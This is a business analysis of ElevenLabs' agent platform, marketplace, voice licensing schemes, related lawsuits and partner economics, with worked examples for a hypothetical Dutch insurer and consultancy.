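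The technical work sounds careful. If a customer asks about a bill, the agent texts a passcode to confirm the caller's identity, then looks up the account. When it can't verify the customer or reach the billing system, it refers them to the website instead of estimating an amount. TELUS Digital says it went from initial contact with the vendor to the first live call in about six weeks. It also spent from November 2025 to February 2026 comparing suppliers, so a company starting from nothing should allow longer.

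The pilot made about 2,300 calls and had three main results:

- The agent reached the right person 19% of the time, which matched TELUS's best human callers.
- Customers rated the calls 8.5 out of 10 on average.
- Customers who received a call were less than half as likely to cancel within 30 days as new internet customers in general.

The contact rate is a poor measure of the agent's performance, because whether someone answers depends mostly on the time of day and the phone number displayed. The satisfaction score is encouraging, but the agent collected it at the end of the call, so it may exclude people who hung up because they disliked talking to a machine.

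The comparison almost certainly exaggerates the calls' effect, although halving cancellations would be worth a lot of money. TELUS did not report choosing at random which customers to call. People who answer an unknown number and agree to talk may be more content or more patient than those who don't. Timing also distorts the result, because someone who cancels on day five never gets a call planned for day 20. The called group would therefore show fewer early cancellations even if the calls did nothing.

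The numbers are also small. If 19% of 2,300 calls reached the right person, the agent spoke to about 440 customers. If 4% of new customers normally leave in the first month, about 18 of the 440 would have left without the call, and the claimed improvement would be about ten people. TELUS gained a net 123,000 internet customers in 2025, so it could easily run a larger trial and pick at random whom to call.

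TELUS Digital is also reporting on work it did for its own parent company, using a supplier whose products it now sells. Still, TELUS is developing five more uses for the technology, and companies don't usually expand a pilot that went badly with customers. The case is decent evidence that a partner can build a working agent on ElevenAgents in a couple of months, but weak evidence that the agent keeps customers from leaving.

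TELUS Digital also uses ElevenLabs voices to train its own call centre staff. New employees practise on simulated customers, and the company says that after more than 90,000 simulations it has cut onboarding time by 20%. It doesn't explain how it measured the reduction, or how much of it came from the voices rather than the simulated practice itself.

### Who must tell callers that they are talking to an AI

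The TELUS agent identified itself as an AI at the start of every call. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required this of most voice agents since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm the date.

Under the Act, the provider must design the agent so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its work. The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious from the circumstances that the agent is an AI, but relying on that exception would be unwise with ElevenLabs' voices, since the company works hard to make them sound human.

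When a partner builds the agent, any of several companies could be the provider. If the insurer in Utrecht hires the Rotterdam consultancy to build a claims agent and runs it under the insurer's name, the insurer is probably both provider and deployer, because it had the system developed and put it into service. If the consultancy builds one claims agent and sells it to ten insurers under its own brand, the consultancy is the provider. ElevenLabs supplies the platform in both cases, and it would be the provider of any agent it built and branded itself. The companies can agree by contract who writes the opening line and who pays for a mistake, but they can't transfer the legal duty.

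The fix takes little work. The partner has the agent say in its first sentence that it is an AI, and tests that the line still plays when a caller interrupts or the call starts in another language.

Marking synthetic audio is harder. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate speech to mark it in a form that software can detect. This duty clearly applies to ElevenLabs, whose models generate the speech. It probably also applies to the company that provides the finished agent, because the agent produces synthetic speech too, but that company would normally rely on ElevenLabs' mark. A label stored in an audio file doesn't work on a phone call, which transmits only the sound. The mark has to be in the sound itself and survive the compression on the line, so a partner should test for it in a recording made at the caller's end.

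The EU changed the compliance timetable in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed.

In *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer*, Dina (2026) applied the December date to ElevenLabs' audio, which was reasonable for the models available when the article appeared on 2 September. Eleven v4 came out on 28 September, and a regulator might treat it as a new system that needed marking from its first day. ElevenLabs could reply that it only put a new model into an existing system. The same question applies to an agent that a partner first launched in October, and partners would have been safer assuming they had no extra time.

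Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). For smaller companies, the Act caps fines at the lower of the two. If the Rotterdam consultancy had a turnover of €6 million, it could be fined at most €180,000, which is more than it would make from the Utrecht insurer in three years.

As deployer, the insurer must also disclose that its agent's voice is artificial if the voice is a deepfake, such as a clone of the chief executive's voice that callers could mistake for the real person.

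## What the ElevenLabs Marketplace sells and how companies buy

The insurer in Utrecht could buy ready-made parts for its claims agent from other companies, and a marketplace for business customers sounds like the obvious place to look. Murphy presents the Summit's announcements as ways for businesses to reach people through AI and "find new ways to generate revenue". That phrase is too vague to establish that the ElevenLabs Marketplace is a store where outside companies sell their own products, though it would fit one.

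Neither ElevenLabs' Partner Program page nor *ElevenAgents*, the company's overview of its agent platform, explains whether the Marketplace lists agents, integrations, whole applications or services. The two pages also don't cover who may sell there, how ElevenLabs reviews products, who bills the customer, what share ElevenLabs keeps or whether customers can buy yet. Other stores' rules are a poor guide to the Marketplace's, because a store for finished agents needs very different checks from one that sells consultants' time.

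A firm that wants to sell through the Marketplace should therefore get the terms in writing before building anything for it. A company that only wants an agent has less reason to wait, because it can already use ElevenLabs' templates and integrations and pay through a cloud provider.

ElevenLabs' Music Marketplace is separate from the ElevenLabs Marketplace, as are the company's voice catalogues, the Voice Library and the Iconic Marketplace. Musicians can earn money on the Music Marketplace when others discover and remix their work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11m to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace*.

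### Agent templates

A template is an agent that ElevenLabs has partly set up in advance. Hou writes in *Introducing Agent Templates* that each one includes a system prompt (the language model's standing instructions), workflows and integrations. ElevenLabs said in a post on 27 April 2026, quoted by TestingCatalog, that there were more than 50 templates. Any ElevenLabs user can open the templates in the ElevenAgents dashboard.

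The templates cover jobs common to many companies. A healthcare receptionist collects patients' details and schedules appointments. A lead qualifier asks potential customers about their budget and timeline, then sends them to the right salesperson. Another template answers new employees' questions about their first weeks at work.

The insurer would probably start with the customer support template. It outlines a support conversation, but the insurer still has to add its own rules and upload the documents the agent will consult. Templates save some early work but leave the insurer with most of the hard part, so Hou's claim that they "remove that cold start entirely" is overstated.

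Experienced builders may find the templates restrictive. One reviewer on *ElevenLabs*, the company's AWS Marketplace page, had used the platform for seven months and liked it, but wanted more freedom to build workflows from scratch. The reviewer also found the documentation hard to read, so a beginner may still need the templates or a partner.

### Connecting the agent to customer records

To be useful, a claims agent needs access to the software that holds customers' policies. ElevenLabs announced built-in connections to other companies' software at its first Summit in November 2025, starting with products such as the customer database HubSpot, according to Speech Technology's *ElevenLabs Partners with Iconic Hollywood Actors*. The integrations now include Twilio for phone calls, Genesys for call centres and Cal.com for appointments.

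Suppose the insurer keeps its customer records in Salesforce. ElevenLabs' *Salesforce* describes the setup, which has four main steps:

1. A Salesforce administrator registers the agent as an external app and copies its key and secret, which work like a username and password.
2. The administrator chooses a "Run As" user, the Salesforce account whose permissions the agent will have.
3. Someone enters the key, the secret and the insurer's Salesforce address in ElevenLabs.
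4. The team checks that the agent can find, open and create records.

When a customer calls, the agent can search for her record and read it. If she is new, it can create a record and confirm the details with her.

The second step needs the most care because the instructions give the app full access to Salesforce, so the chosen account's permissions determine what the agent can see. ElevenLabs suggests using either a system administrator's profile or a custom profile that covers only the records the agent needs. An administrator's profile would be a bad choice for a claims agent. In the manual version of the setup, the language model writes the database search, so a persuasive caller might get it to look up somebody else. If the account can't open medical reports, the agent can't read them out, whatever the caller says.

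The insurer also has to decide how long ElevenLabs may keep its calls. ElevenAgents lets customers set retention periods for conversations and audio. However, the Salesforce integration doesn't support zero retention mode, which is for customers who don't want ElevenLabs to keep the content. An insurer that needs this mode would have to connect its records another way.

The integration can answer customers' emails as well as their calls. When the agent replies to an email, it automatically copies everyone who was copied on the customer's message. An employee might notice that one of those people shouldn't see the details of a settlement, but the agent may not.

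The insurer must also enter the email address that Salesforce uses to create cases from incoming emails. If it leaves the field blank, the integration tries to detect the address, and an error can make the agent respond to its own email.

Before launch, the insurer can run automated tests in ElevenAgents, such as checking that the agent refuses to discuss another person's policy. The insurer can then try a new version on live traffic alongside the old one and search the transcripts for problems. These tools are more useful than a polished demonstration because real callers give the wrong policy number and change the subject.

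### Adding a product from another supplier

Suppose the insurer also wants the agent to estimate car repair costs using a specialist company's software. The closest documented equivalent to installing a Marketplace product is connecting that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard 11ai used to access other tools.

The insurer enters the address of the supplier's server and any access token the supplier provided. ElevenLabs tests the connection and lists the server's tools. The insurer then attaches the server to its agent. The insurer can require approval before the agent uses any of the supplier's tools, or set the rule separately for each tool. Waiting for approval during a phone call would be awkward, so the insurer might let the agent request estimates freely and require approval only when a tool would commit the insurer to a payment.

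The supplier receives whatever the agent sends to the supplier's tool, such as the car's registration number and a description of the damage. The agent doesn't need to send the customer's name or bank details, and the insurer should check that it isn't sending them.

ElevenLabs warns that a supplier can also change its tools after the insurer has tested them. The insurer could approve the repair estimator in March and be using a different version in April, even if it hasn't changed its own agent. ElevenLabs' *MCP integration security* makes the customer responsible for outside servers, which ElevenLabs "does not manage, endorse, or secure".

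Templates help a company start an agent, and integrations connect the agent to software the company already uses. To buy an outside product, the insurer first has to find the supplier, investigate it and agree a price. A marketplace could make such products easier to find and compare by putting them in one place.

Checking the products would be worth much more. If ElevenLabs tested each product, listed the data and permissions it needed, and tested it again after every update, a small customer could safely use products it has no staff to investigate. Without those checks, the Marketplace might make buyers less careful, because many would take a listing under ElevenLabs' name as a recommendation. Until the insurer has seen what ElevenLabs promises about a product, it should treat that product like any other outside server.

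### Paying through AWS or Google Cloud

Companies can also buy ElevenLabs' own software through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. The main attraction is that these purchases can help a company reach the minimum it has promised to spend with its cloud provider. Large companies often make such promises, covering a year or more, in return for lower prices, and they may have to pay the difference if they spend less.

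On AWS, the insurer requests a private offer, and ElevenLabs replies with a custom quote. If the insurer accepts, the charge appears on its regular AWS invoice. The purchase "can count toward your AWS commitment", according to the listing, which doesn't give a percentage or a cap. The insurer has to check its own agreement with AWS for those.

Google's route is similar. ElevenLabs first offered ElevenAgents, text-to-speech and dubbing through it in 2025. Customers can now buy all three ElevenLabs platforms with money already committed to Google Cloud, ElevenLabs said when Google named it a 2026 partner of the year. When ElevenLabs introduced this option, only enterprise customers could use it.

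Suppose the insurer has committed to spend $2 million on AWS this year but will use only $1.7 million of Amazon's own services. It also wants a $200,000 ElevenLabs contract. The example assumes that marketplace purchases can cover up to 25% of the commitment, that AWS charges for any shortfall at the end of the year, and that ElevenLabs quotes the same price whether the insurer buys directly or through the marketplace.

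| Cost to the insurer | Buying directly from ElevenLabs | Buying through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own services | $1,700,000 | $1,700,000 |
| ElevenLabs contract | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Shortfall owed to AWS | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,200,000** | **$2,000,000** |

The cap in this example is $500,000, so the whole ElevenLabs contract counts. Buying through AWS saves $200,000, which makes the software effectively free. If the cap were 5%, only $100,000 would count and the saving would halve. If the insurer were going to use $2 million of Amazon's services anyway, it would save nothing, though it would still have one less supplier to pay separately.

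This can distort a buying decision, because almost any software looks cheap in November when $300,000 is about to go to waste. The agent still needs installation and support, which could easily cost more than the ElevenLabs contract. If the insurer regularly falls short of its commitment, it would do better to commit to spending less with AWS next time.

The insurer should also read the listing with some caution, because AWS doesn't guarantee sellers' descriptions. The listing advertises agents in more than 90 languages, while ElevenLabs' documentation gives 31 in one place and more than 70 in another. The counts may refer to different models or dates. Dutch is unlikely to be a problem, but a company that serves callers in a less common language should test the exact model it plans to use.

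The customer reviews give little information about buying through AWS. There are only two, and one reviewer, Prateek Rao, says he subscribed directly through ElevenLabs. He is happy with the voices but complains that regenerating a whole paragraph to fix one pronunciation uses up credits quickly. This problem matters more for making videos, as his team does, than for answering claims calls.

It's also unclear from the listings where a customer's data goes. The AWS product is labeled "Deployed on AWS", but Ashish Uchil, who works on partnerships at ElevenLabs, calls Google Cloud "the infrastructure foundation that makes everything we build possible". ElevenLabs may well use both. It offers to keep data in the US, the EU or India, but an insurer with strict rules about suppliers should ask which company's computers will process its calls.

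Partners can sell through these stores too. On AWS, the consulting firm zeb sells *Amazon Connect Virtual Agent with ElevenLabs Voice AI Integration*, which combines ElevenLabs' voices with Amazon's call centre software and tools for building agents. The agent can book appointments or retrieve account data during a call, then transfer the caller to a person. Like ElevenLabs, zeb gives prices only on request.

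A firm like zeb can already sell through AWS's marketplace, which has many customers with money to use up. To attract such sellers, the ElevenLabs Marketplace will need to offer something AWS can't, probably access to companies that already run agents on ElevenAgents. Selling those companies a product to add to a working agent is much easier than selling them a new call centre system.

### Selling to the British government

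Public bodies in Britain have a separate way to buy from ElevenLabs, through G-Cloud. This government framework lets them buy cloud services on terms agreed in advance, without running a full tender each time. Five ElevenLabs services are listed in the software section of the latest version, G-Cloud 15, according to *ElevenLabs lists five services on the UK government's GBP 14B cloud framework* (Dina, 2026).

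A council that wants an agent to take calls about housing repairs could therefore buy one with less paperwork. It would still have to make sure the agent works for tenants, including those who are upset or hard of hearing.

The listing doesn't guarantee ElevenLabs any sales. The £14 billion is for the whole framework, which covers many suppliers. The British government also signed an agreement with ElevenLabs in June, but made no commitment to buy anything.

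## How voice owners license their voices and get paid

Licensed voices still reach ElevenLabs customers through two schemes that predate the November announcements. The Voice Library is open to almost anyone who can make a clean recording, while the Iconic Marketplace is for famous people, the estates of famous people who have died, and companies that own well-known characters. The announcements don't appear to have changed anything for voice owners. Their terms date from March, and the ElevenLabs Marketplace is a separate business.

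### From recording to sharing

To add a voice to the Voice Library, its owner first needs a Professional Voice Clone, a model trained on a long recording of one person. Instant clones, which ElevenLabs makes from short clips, can't be added to the Library.

She uploads at least 30 minutes of speech, though ElevenLabs' *Payouts* recommends about two hours. The clone copies her delivery as well as her voice, so to attract audiobook publishers, she should upload recordings of herself reading books. She then has a limited time to read a short text aloud, and ElevenLabs checks that her voice matches the recordings. This test, called Voice Captcha, should stop people from cloning a stranger's voice from a podcast. Training the clone usually takes a few hours.

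Cloning a voice requires the Creator plan, which cost $22 a month in 2025. The voice owner can switch to a cheaper plan afterwards and keep earning, but according to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?*, only people on the Creator plan or above can access the sharing settings and usage figures.

To publish the voice, she writes a description, adds labels such as language and accent, and accepts ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), the contract for voice owners. The voice must be her own, and she must not live in Illinois. Someone at ElevenLabs then reviews the submission. The company rejects voices that sound like children, even when the speaker is an adult.

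She can also turn on Live Moderation, which checks whether the text customers want her voice to speak falls into a prohibited category. It doesn't catch everything, and it can delay the audio. Customers can filter out moderated voices, so she may get less work. If she turns it on later, it applies only to customers who add her voice after that.

### Notice periods and withdrawal

A voice owner's most important decision is the notice period, which is how long existing customers can keep using her voice after she withdraws it. She can choose no notice period, or one from 30 days to two years. A longer period earns a higher rate. She can extend the period later but not shorten it.

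If she chooses two years and withdraws in March 2027, her voice disappears from the Library immediately, but anyone who has already used or saved it can keep generating new speech with it until March 2029 and can keep the resulting audio permanently. She can't delete the voice during that time. ElevenLabs can remove it at any time without notice.

In a post about creators' earnings, ElevenLabs (2026) advertises "consent and revocation controls built in". That description is fair for voice owners with no notice period, but those who chose a two-year notice period to get the higher rate have given up most of their power to revoke.

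### What a month's use pays

ElevenLabs no longer advertises a standard rate. In 2025 a company guide gave it as about $0.03 per 1,000 characters, but the page now at that address, *Turn your voice into passive income*, gives no figure. The actual rate depends on the notice period and the customer's plan. When payouts began in February 2024, voice owners could also set their own rates, but ElevenLabs has since closed that option to new voices.

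Here is a month for the narrator at the 2025 rate. The amounts of use are invented.

| Use of her voice | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech generated by paying customers | 2 million characters | $0.03 per 1,000 characters | $60 |
| Calls handled by agents | 3,000 minutes | At most $0.01 per minute | At most $30 |
| Speech generated by free users | 500,000 characters | Nothing | $0 |
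| **Total** | | | **At most $90** |

Two million characters is roughly 40 to 50 hours of speech, so $60 is not much. She can block new free users, but that would probably reduce how much people use her voice overall and make it less visible in the Library's trending list.

ElevenLabs pays voice owners about once a week through the payments company Stripe, usually after their balance passes $10. Those outside the US may lose 30% of their earnings from American customers to US tax, unless a tax treaty gives them a lower rate and they file the form to claim it.

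Voice owners had earned a total of $11 million by November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later. ElevenLabs counted over 10,400 earners at that point. If all of them were active for the whole six months, they averaged about $176 a month each.

These totals don't show how the money is divided among voice owners. If a few popular voices get most of the use, which seems likely, most owners earn much less than the average. ElevenLabs could settle the question by publishing the median payout.

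### Requesting Michael Caine's voice

The Iconic Marketplace works more like a talent agency. Suppose a studio wants Michael Caine's voice to narrate a documentary about London. The studio finds him in the catalogue and submits a request describing the format, audience and intended use. ElevenLabs then connects the studio with Caine or his representatives, who can refuse the request.

If the two sides agree, they sign a licence that sets the permitted uses, countries and duration. Nobody can generate the audio until they sign, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices*. A request for a star can take several weeks or longer. ElevenLabs lists no prices, and its *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* doesn't explain whether the company takes a share of the fee.

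Caine has also licensed his voice to ElevenReader, the company's reading app, where it can narrate books, articles and PDFs. That licence doesn't cover the studio's documentary, which needs its own because it is a commercial project.

When someone has died, their estate or another rights holder decides whether to license their voice. ElevenLabs works with CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the rights of famous people, to bring in more estates. In July 2026 Netflix used a recreation of Gene Wilder's voice to narrate a reality show based on Willy Wonka. Wilder died in 2016, and his estate approved the recreation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026). His widow said the family supported it.

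An estate can sign the contract for a dead person's voice, but its permission doesn't show what that person would have wanted. John Wayne, for example, died in 1979 and could hardly have left instructions about voice cloning. Living people can put their wishes in a will, and actors who care about this probably should.

It isn't always clear what the voices are based on, either. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* reports that the original 28 voices included Mark Twain's and Alan Turing's, recreated from archival recordings. No recording of either man's voice is known to survive, so that can't be quite right. Neither voice was in the catalogue a year later.

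By then a third of the 39 voices listed were characters owned by the toy company Hasbro, such as Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head. Hasbro can approve the use of a character, but an actor originally voiced it. ElevenLabs doesn't explain whose performances it used, or whether those actors agreed or receive a share.

### Using licensed voices in partners' agents

The Rotterdam consultancy can use a Voice Library voice in the claims agent it builds for the insurer in Utrecht. If the agent is on calls for 20,000 minutes a month, the voice owner earns at most $200, or $0.01 a minute, which is less than half the 2025 rate for generated speech. The gap mostly disappears if ElevenLabs also counts the time when the caller is talking, as the phrase "conversation minutes" suggests.

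The consultancy needs to check the notice period before it chooses a voice. If a voice has no notice period, the agent loses it as soon as the owner withdraws it. A long notice period gives the consultancy time to find a replacement. An Infinity voice, which ElevenLabs makes from licensed recordings and promises to keep available, is safer. Live Moderation is a drawback for this agent because callers notice the delay it adds.

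The addendum lets voice owners choose whether to offer their voices in ElevenReader, but it gives ElevenLabs the right to offer them in ElevenAgents and describes no separate way to refuse. The narrator in Leeds may be happy to read novels but dislike her voice being used to collect debts. Live Moderation would help her only if debt collection were a prohibited category.

An Iconic Marketplace voice would be much harder to use. ElevenLabs lists films, advertising, games and audiobooks among suitable projects, but not customer service. Its Hasbro licences are open to "developers and enterprises", so an interactive character may be possible. The consultancy would have to get the rights holder's approval for this insurer and this job. Caine can read a documentary script before he agrees to it, but an agent generates its lines during the call, so his representatives would probably want strict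 limits on what the agent could discuss.

### The lawsuit over "Bella" and "Adam"

In August 2024, two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in Delaware. They alleged that the company had trained two of its standard voices, "Bella" and "Adam", on their audiobooks without permission, and that customers could use the copies for free. They claimed that this violated copyright law and their right to control the commercial use of their identities.

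The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. It was the first settlement in any of 48 copyright suits against AI companies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025). The terms are confidential, so it isn't known whether the narrators received any money. The settlement didn't resolve whether ElevenLabs had broken the law.

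ElevenLabs' guide to its voices says most of its ready-made voices come from "legal, paid partnerships with professional voice actors." Actors would like that assurance to cover all of them. For voices that users upload, Voice Captcha and human review now make it harder to copy someone's voice without permission. Actors can also search the Voice Library with a clip of their own speech, which should turn up a close copy if someone has shared one.

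### The Illinois lawsuit over training data

Those checks don't address a second objection, about the recordings ElevenLabs used to train its underlying models. A person can agree to the sale of her voice clone without agreeing to let a company train its models on the 200 audiobooks she recorded earlier for publishers.

Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs on 11 May 2026. The law firm Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company took their voices from public recordings, extracted their voiceprints and built them into its models. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the biometric law used in the earlier suit against Fireflies.

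In their complaint, the plaintiffs contrast the permission ElevenLabs seeks from celebrities with its treatment of working professionals. That is slightly unfair, because the Voice Library also requires the owner's consent. But they have a good point about training. They say ElevenLabs has never publicly identified the people whose recordings it used, so an actor can't easily find out whether she is among them, let alone object.

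The hardest legal question is whether training a model on someone's speech counts as collecting their voiceprint. The complaint quotes ElevenLabs' privacy notice, which describes analysing a speaker's characteristics "to formulate a distinct voice model". That description fits cloning well, but it is weaker evidence about general training, in which a model learns from many speakers at once and may keep no separate record of any of them.

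Illinois plaintiffs sued nine technology companies that week, including ElevenLabs, and none responded to a request for comment, according to WYMG's *Tech giants sued over stealing voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*. Google has since asked the court to dismiss the suit against it. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, Google argues that the plaintiffs haven't identified which recordings it used or given facts to show that it extracted their voiceprints. ElevenLabs could argue the same, but because it sells voice cloning, it may have more trouble persuading a judge that it doesn't handle voiceprints.

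The law allows up to $5,000 for each reckless violation, and the complaint cites five provisions. The seven plaintiffs could therefore receive at most $175,000 in total under that law, a small sum for ElevenLabs. A class of 10,000 people could receive up to $250 million. The plaintiffs also want the court to make ElevenLabs destroy or retrain the models, which could disrupt every customer that uses them.

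ElevenLabs had barred Illinois residents from sharing voices in the Library by March, two months before the suit. It gives no reason in the addendum, but the biometric law is the likely reason. The ban reduces the company's legal risk and also prevents the seven plaintiffs from earning anything from the Library.

### Lost work

Actors also worry that clones will replace them. *ElevenLabs risks alienating voice actors and unions*, by the investment research firm Sacra, calls a licensed voice "a reusable labor asset" that can substitute for future recording sessions. Sacra adds that unions already treat consent and control over use as core bargaining issues.

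SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, spent almost a year on strike against video game companies, largely over AI. The contract that ended the dispute in July 2025 lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. A Voice Library owner with a two-year notice period can't suspend her consent for existing customers.

ElevenLabs responds that actors used to receive a single fee for a recording, whereas a clone keeps earning them money. Caine made a similar case when he joined: "It's not about replacing voices; it's about amplifying them."

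Audiobook narration costs $250 to $400 per finished hour, according to Loevy & Loevy. At the 2025 rate, a voice clone earns its owner about $1.20 to $1.60 per hour of speech, so it would have to produce at least 150 hours of paid audio to match the price of one finished hour of narration.

The comparison is a little harsh, because the clone takes none of her time after the first recording, and many of its customers couldn't have afforded a narrator. But she can still lose more than the clone earns her if even a few of her regular clients switch to AI voices. Keeping her voice out of the Library wouldn't prevent that, since it has more than 10,000 others.

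## How the three products support and compete with one another

The insurer in Utrecht and its consultancy in Rotterdam are invented examples that help show who would gain if one customer used all three November products. In this example, the insurer gets its claims agent from the consultancy, adds the car repair estimator through the ElevenLabs Marketplace a year later, and then gives ElevenAI to 600 employees. This assumes that the Marketplace will sell other companies' software, which is likely but unconfirmed.

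### One customer, three purchases

The consultancy earns most at the start, from installation, support and a referral fee. ElevenLabs gets a $200,000 yearly contract that its own sales staff didn't have to find. Once the agent is live, the insurer builds up thousands of recorded conversations. It can use them to correct the agent's instructions and, when ElevenLabs' fine-tuning service starts, to train models on the way its policyholders talk. Memory would add to this history, which a rival's agent would have to start without.

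The repair estimator involves less money. Its maker gets a customer it might never have found, along with registration numbers and descriptions of damage, and ElevenLabs might take a share of the price. ElevenLabs would also learn what insurers are willing to pay for. Buying the estimator does little to tie the insurer to ElevenLabs, because the estimator connects through MCP, which many other agent platforms support.

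ElevenAI would bring in no revenue at first, since Sacra describes the early access as free. The consultancy may earn nothing from it either, because there is hardly anything to install. But after a year the insurer would have an archive of 600 people's meetings, and moving it to another notetaker would be inconvenient. The claims team could also have an agent draft letters after its meetings, which would increase the insurer's use of ElevenAgents.

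Some of these links exist or are on the way, while others are guesses about what the products could do together.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Consultancies bring customers to ElevenAgents | Announced and running |
| Partners use cloud marketplaces to speed up a purchase | Announced and running |
| ElevenAI hands follow-up tasks to ElevenAgents | Announced, in preview |
| ElevenLabs tunes models on data from a customer's live agents | Announced, planned |
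| Consultancies sell their own products in the ElevenLabs Marketplace | Possible |
| Consultancies earn a fee when a customer adopts ElevenAI | Possible |
| Staff meetings supply better information to customer service agents | Possible |
| Marketplace products work inside ElevenAI | Possible |

All the announced links between the products involve ElevenAgents or help sell it. The connection between ElevenAI and the Marketplace is the most speculative, and a company could easily use either without the other.

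### How buyers and sellers attract one another

More customers in a marketplace can make it worthwhile for other companies to build products and train staff, and the better choice of products and installers then attracts more customers. Economists call this an indirect network effect.

The effect can be real and still be small. Suppose that every 100 new customers attract five sellers, and that each seller's product persuades four more companies to choose ElevenLabs. The first 100 customers lead to 20 more, those 20 lead to another four, and so on. If *a* is the number of sellers each customer attracts and *b* is the number of customers each seller attracts, then:

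**Total customers = initial customers ÷ (1 − a × b), as long as a × b is less than 1**

Here *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 4, so 100 customers eventually become 125. ElevenLabs benefits from the extra 25, but it still has to find the other 100 itself. Growth would sustain itself only if each seller brought in at least 20 customers, and few add-ons are attractive enough to do that.

The Marketplace won't attract sellers if it has too few buyers. If the maker of the repair estimator spends $60,000 on building and supporting a listing and earns $6,000 a year from each insurer, it needs ten insurers to recover the money in a year. In a recruitment advertisement, *Product & Platform Partnerships*, ElevenLabs claims to have thousands of business customers, but only a few can be car insurers. Specialist products, which would make the Marketplace most useful, are therefore the hardest to attract.

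Poor listings cause the opposite problem. A customer who tries two bad products may not look at a third, and adding more listings then only makes the good ones harder to find. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, users had already made more than three million custom chatbots, which is probably more than most businesses wanted to search through.

The feedback also weakens when sellers work equally well with several platforms. If the repair estimator runs just as well on a competitor's agents, it gives the insurer no reason to prefer ElevenLabs. Consultancies can also work with several platforms. In February 2025, Deloitte announced an alliance with Genesys, which makes call centre software (Deloitte, 2025), and a month later it announced another with Genesys's competitor NICE. It can recommend ElevenLabs to one client and NICE to the next. This is good for the clients, but it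 means that signing Deloitte gives ElevenLabs a chance to win them with no preference over its competitors.

### ElevenAI and the notetakers that buy transcription

Fyxer buys all its transcription from ElevenLabs and also competes with ElevenAI, so ElevenLabs earns money whichever app a customer chooses. Fyxer is in a less comfortable position because a competitor now sets the price it pays for transcription, can see how much audio it processes, and decides when it gets a better model.

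So far ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have used that power. In November it released Scribe v3, which has improved speaker labels, to outside developers as well as its agent customers, according to Sacra. Keeping the model for ElevenAI would have been an obvious way to favour its own app. In its account of the Fyxer trial, ElevenLabs also invites other teams to build on the same transcription, so it evidently wants to keep selling to notetakers. But it doesn't mention ElevenAI there or promise equal treatment.

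Fyxer can partly protect itself by repeating its comparison of transcription providers at any time. A cautious company in Fyxer's position would keep a second provider connected and send it a small share of meetings, so that it could switch in a day. It would also want a contract that gives it new models on the day ElevenAI gets them, requires long notice of price rises, and bans the use of its data to develop ElevenAI.

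The conflict will probably stay mild while ElevenAI is a free preview. It would become serious if ElevenLabs sold ElevenAI for less than it costs Fyxer to run a notetaker, including transcription. ElevenLabs could afford to do that if it saw the app mainly as a way to sell agents.

### ElevenLabs' engineers and the integrators

ElevenLabs employs forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to get its agents running. According to ElevenLabs' *Launch AI agents with Forward Deployed Engineers*, they plan the system, connect it to the customer's software, launch it and keep improving it. The company ties each project to a measure such as the share of calls the agent resolves.

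Integrators sell almost exactly the same work as ElevenLabs' own forward deployed engineers. ElevenLabs' *Meet our Forward Deployed Engineers* advertises that these engineers "manage every part of implementation", including compliance and helping staff adapt, and that they have worked with hundreds of enterprises. ElevenLabs also hires deployment strategists, who meet its most important customers to find out where an agent would help most, a kind of advice for which BCG charges a good deal.

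Partners have some reason to expect that ElevenLabs will leave work for them. Its engineers teach the customer's own team what they have learned so that the team can expand the system, and a partner could take over at that point. The arrangement with TELUS Digital goes further, because the partner also handles the installation. Enterprise DNA (2026), a consulting and training firm, read that deal as a sign that ElevenAgents was ready for large-scale use. The deal at least suggests that ElevenLabs is willing to let another company install its product.

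ElevenLabs' engineers will probably take the largest and most unusual projects and leave the rest to partners. That would suit the Rotterdam consultancy well, but Deloitte might be less happy because it wants the largest projects.

If ElevenLabs includes its engineers' time in a big software contract, a consultancy has to compete with help that looks free. Salesforce's partners face the same problem. Salesforce treats its deployment engineers as "an investment by Salesforce in our customers", but it also plans to let customers buy the engineers' services. Charging for the engineers would be fairer to integrators, because customers could then compare the two prices.

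ElevenLabs could settle most of this with a simple public rule. For example, it could promise that its engineers won't offer to install an agent for a customer a partner has registered unless the partner agrees. ElevenLabs would then give up some control over its most valuable projects, so it may prefer to decide case by case.

### When a new feature replaces a partner's product

Three of the November announcements could hurt companies that build on ElevenAgents. Memory would compete with software that keeps customer histories for agents, Routines with automation tools, and Interaction Engine with products that choose between language models. A start-up selling such an add-on could lose most of its market in a single update, even if its version were better, because customers tend to use what is already built in.

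In its advertisement for the partnerships job, ElevenLabs asks the new employee to act as "the voice of the ecosystem to Product" and to influence product plans according to what partners and the market need. This gives partners someone to take their complaints to. It could also work against them, because an employee who knows which partner products sell best could tell ElevenLabs which features to build next.

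Customers usually benefit when a platform adds a common feature, so it would be unreasonable for ElevenLabs to promise never to compete with products listed on the Marketplace. Giving sellers early warning would be more realistic. With six months' notice of a competing feature, they could change their products or stop hiring.

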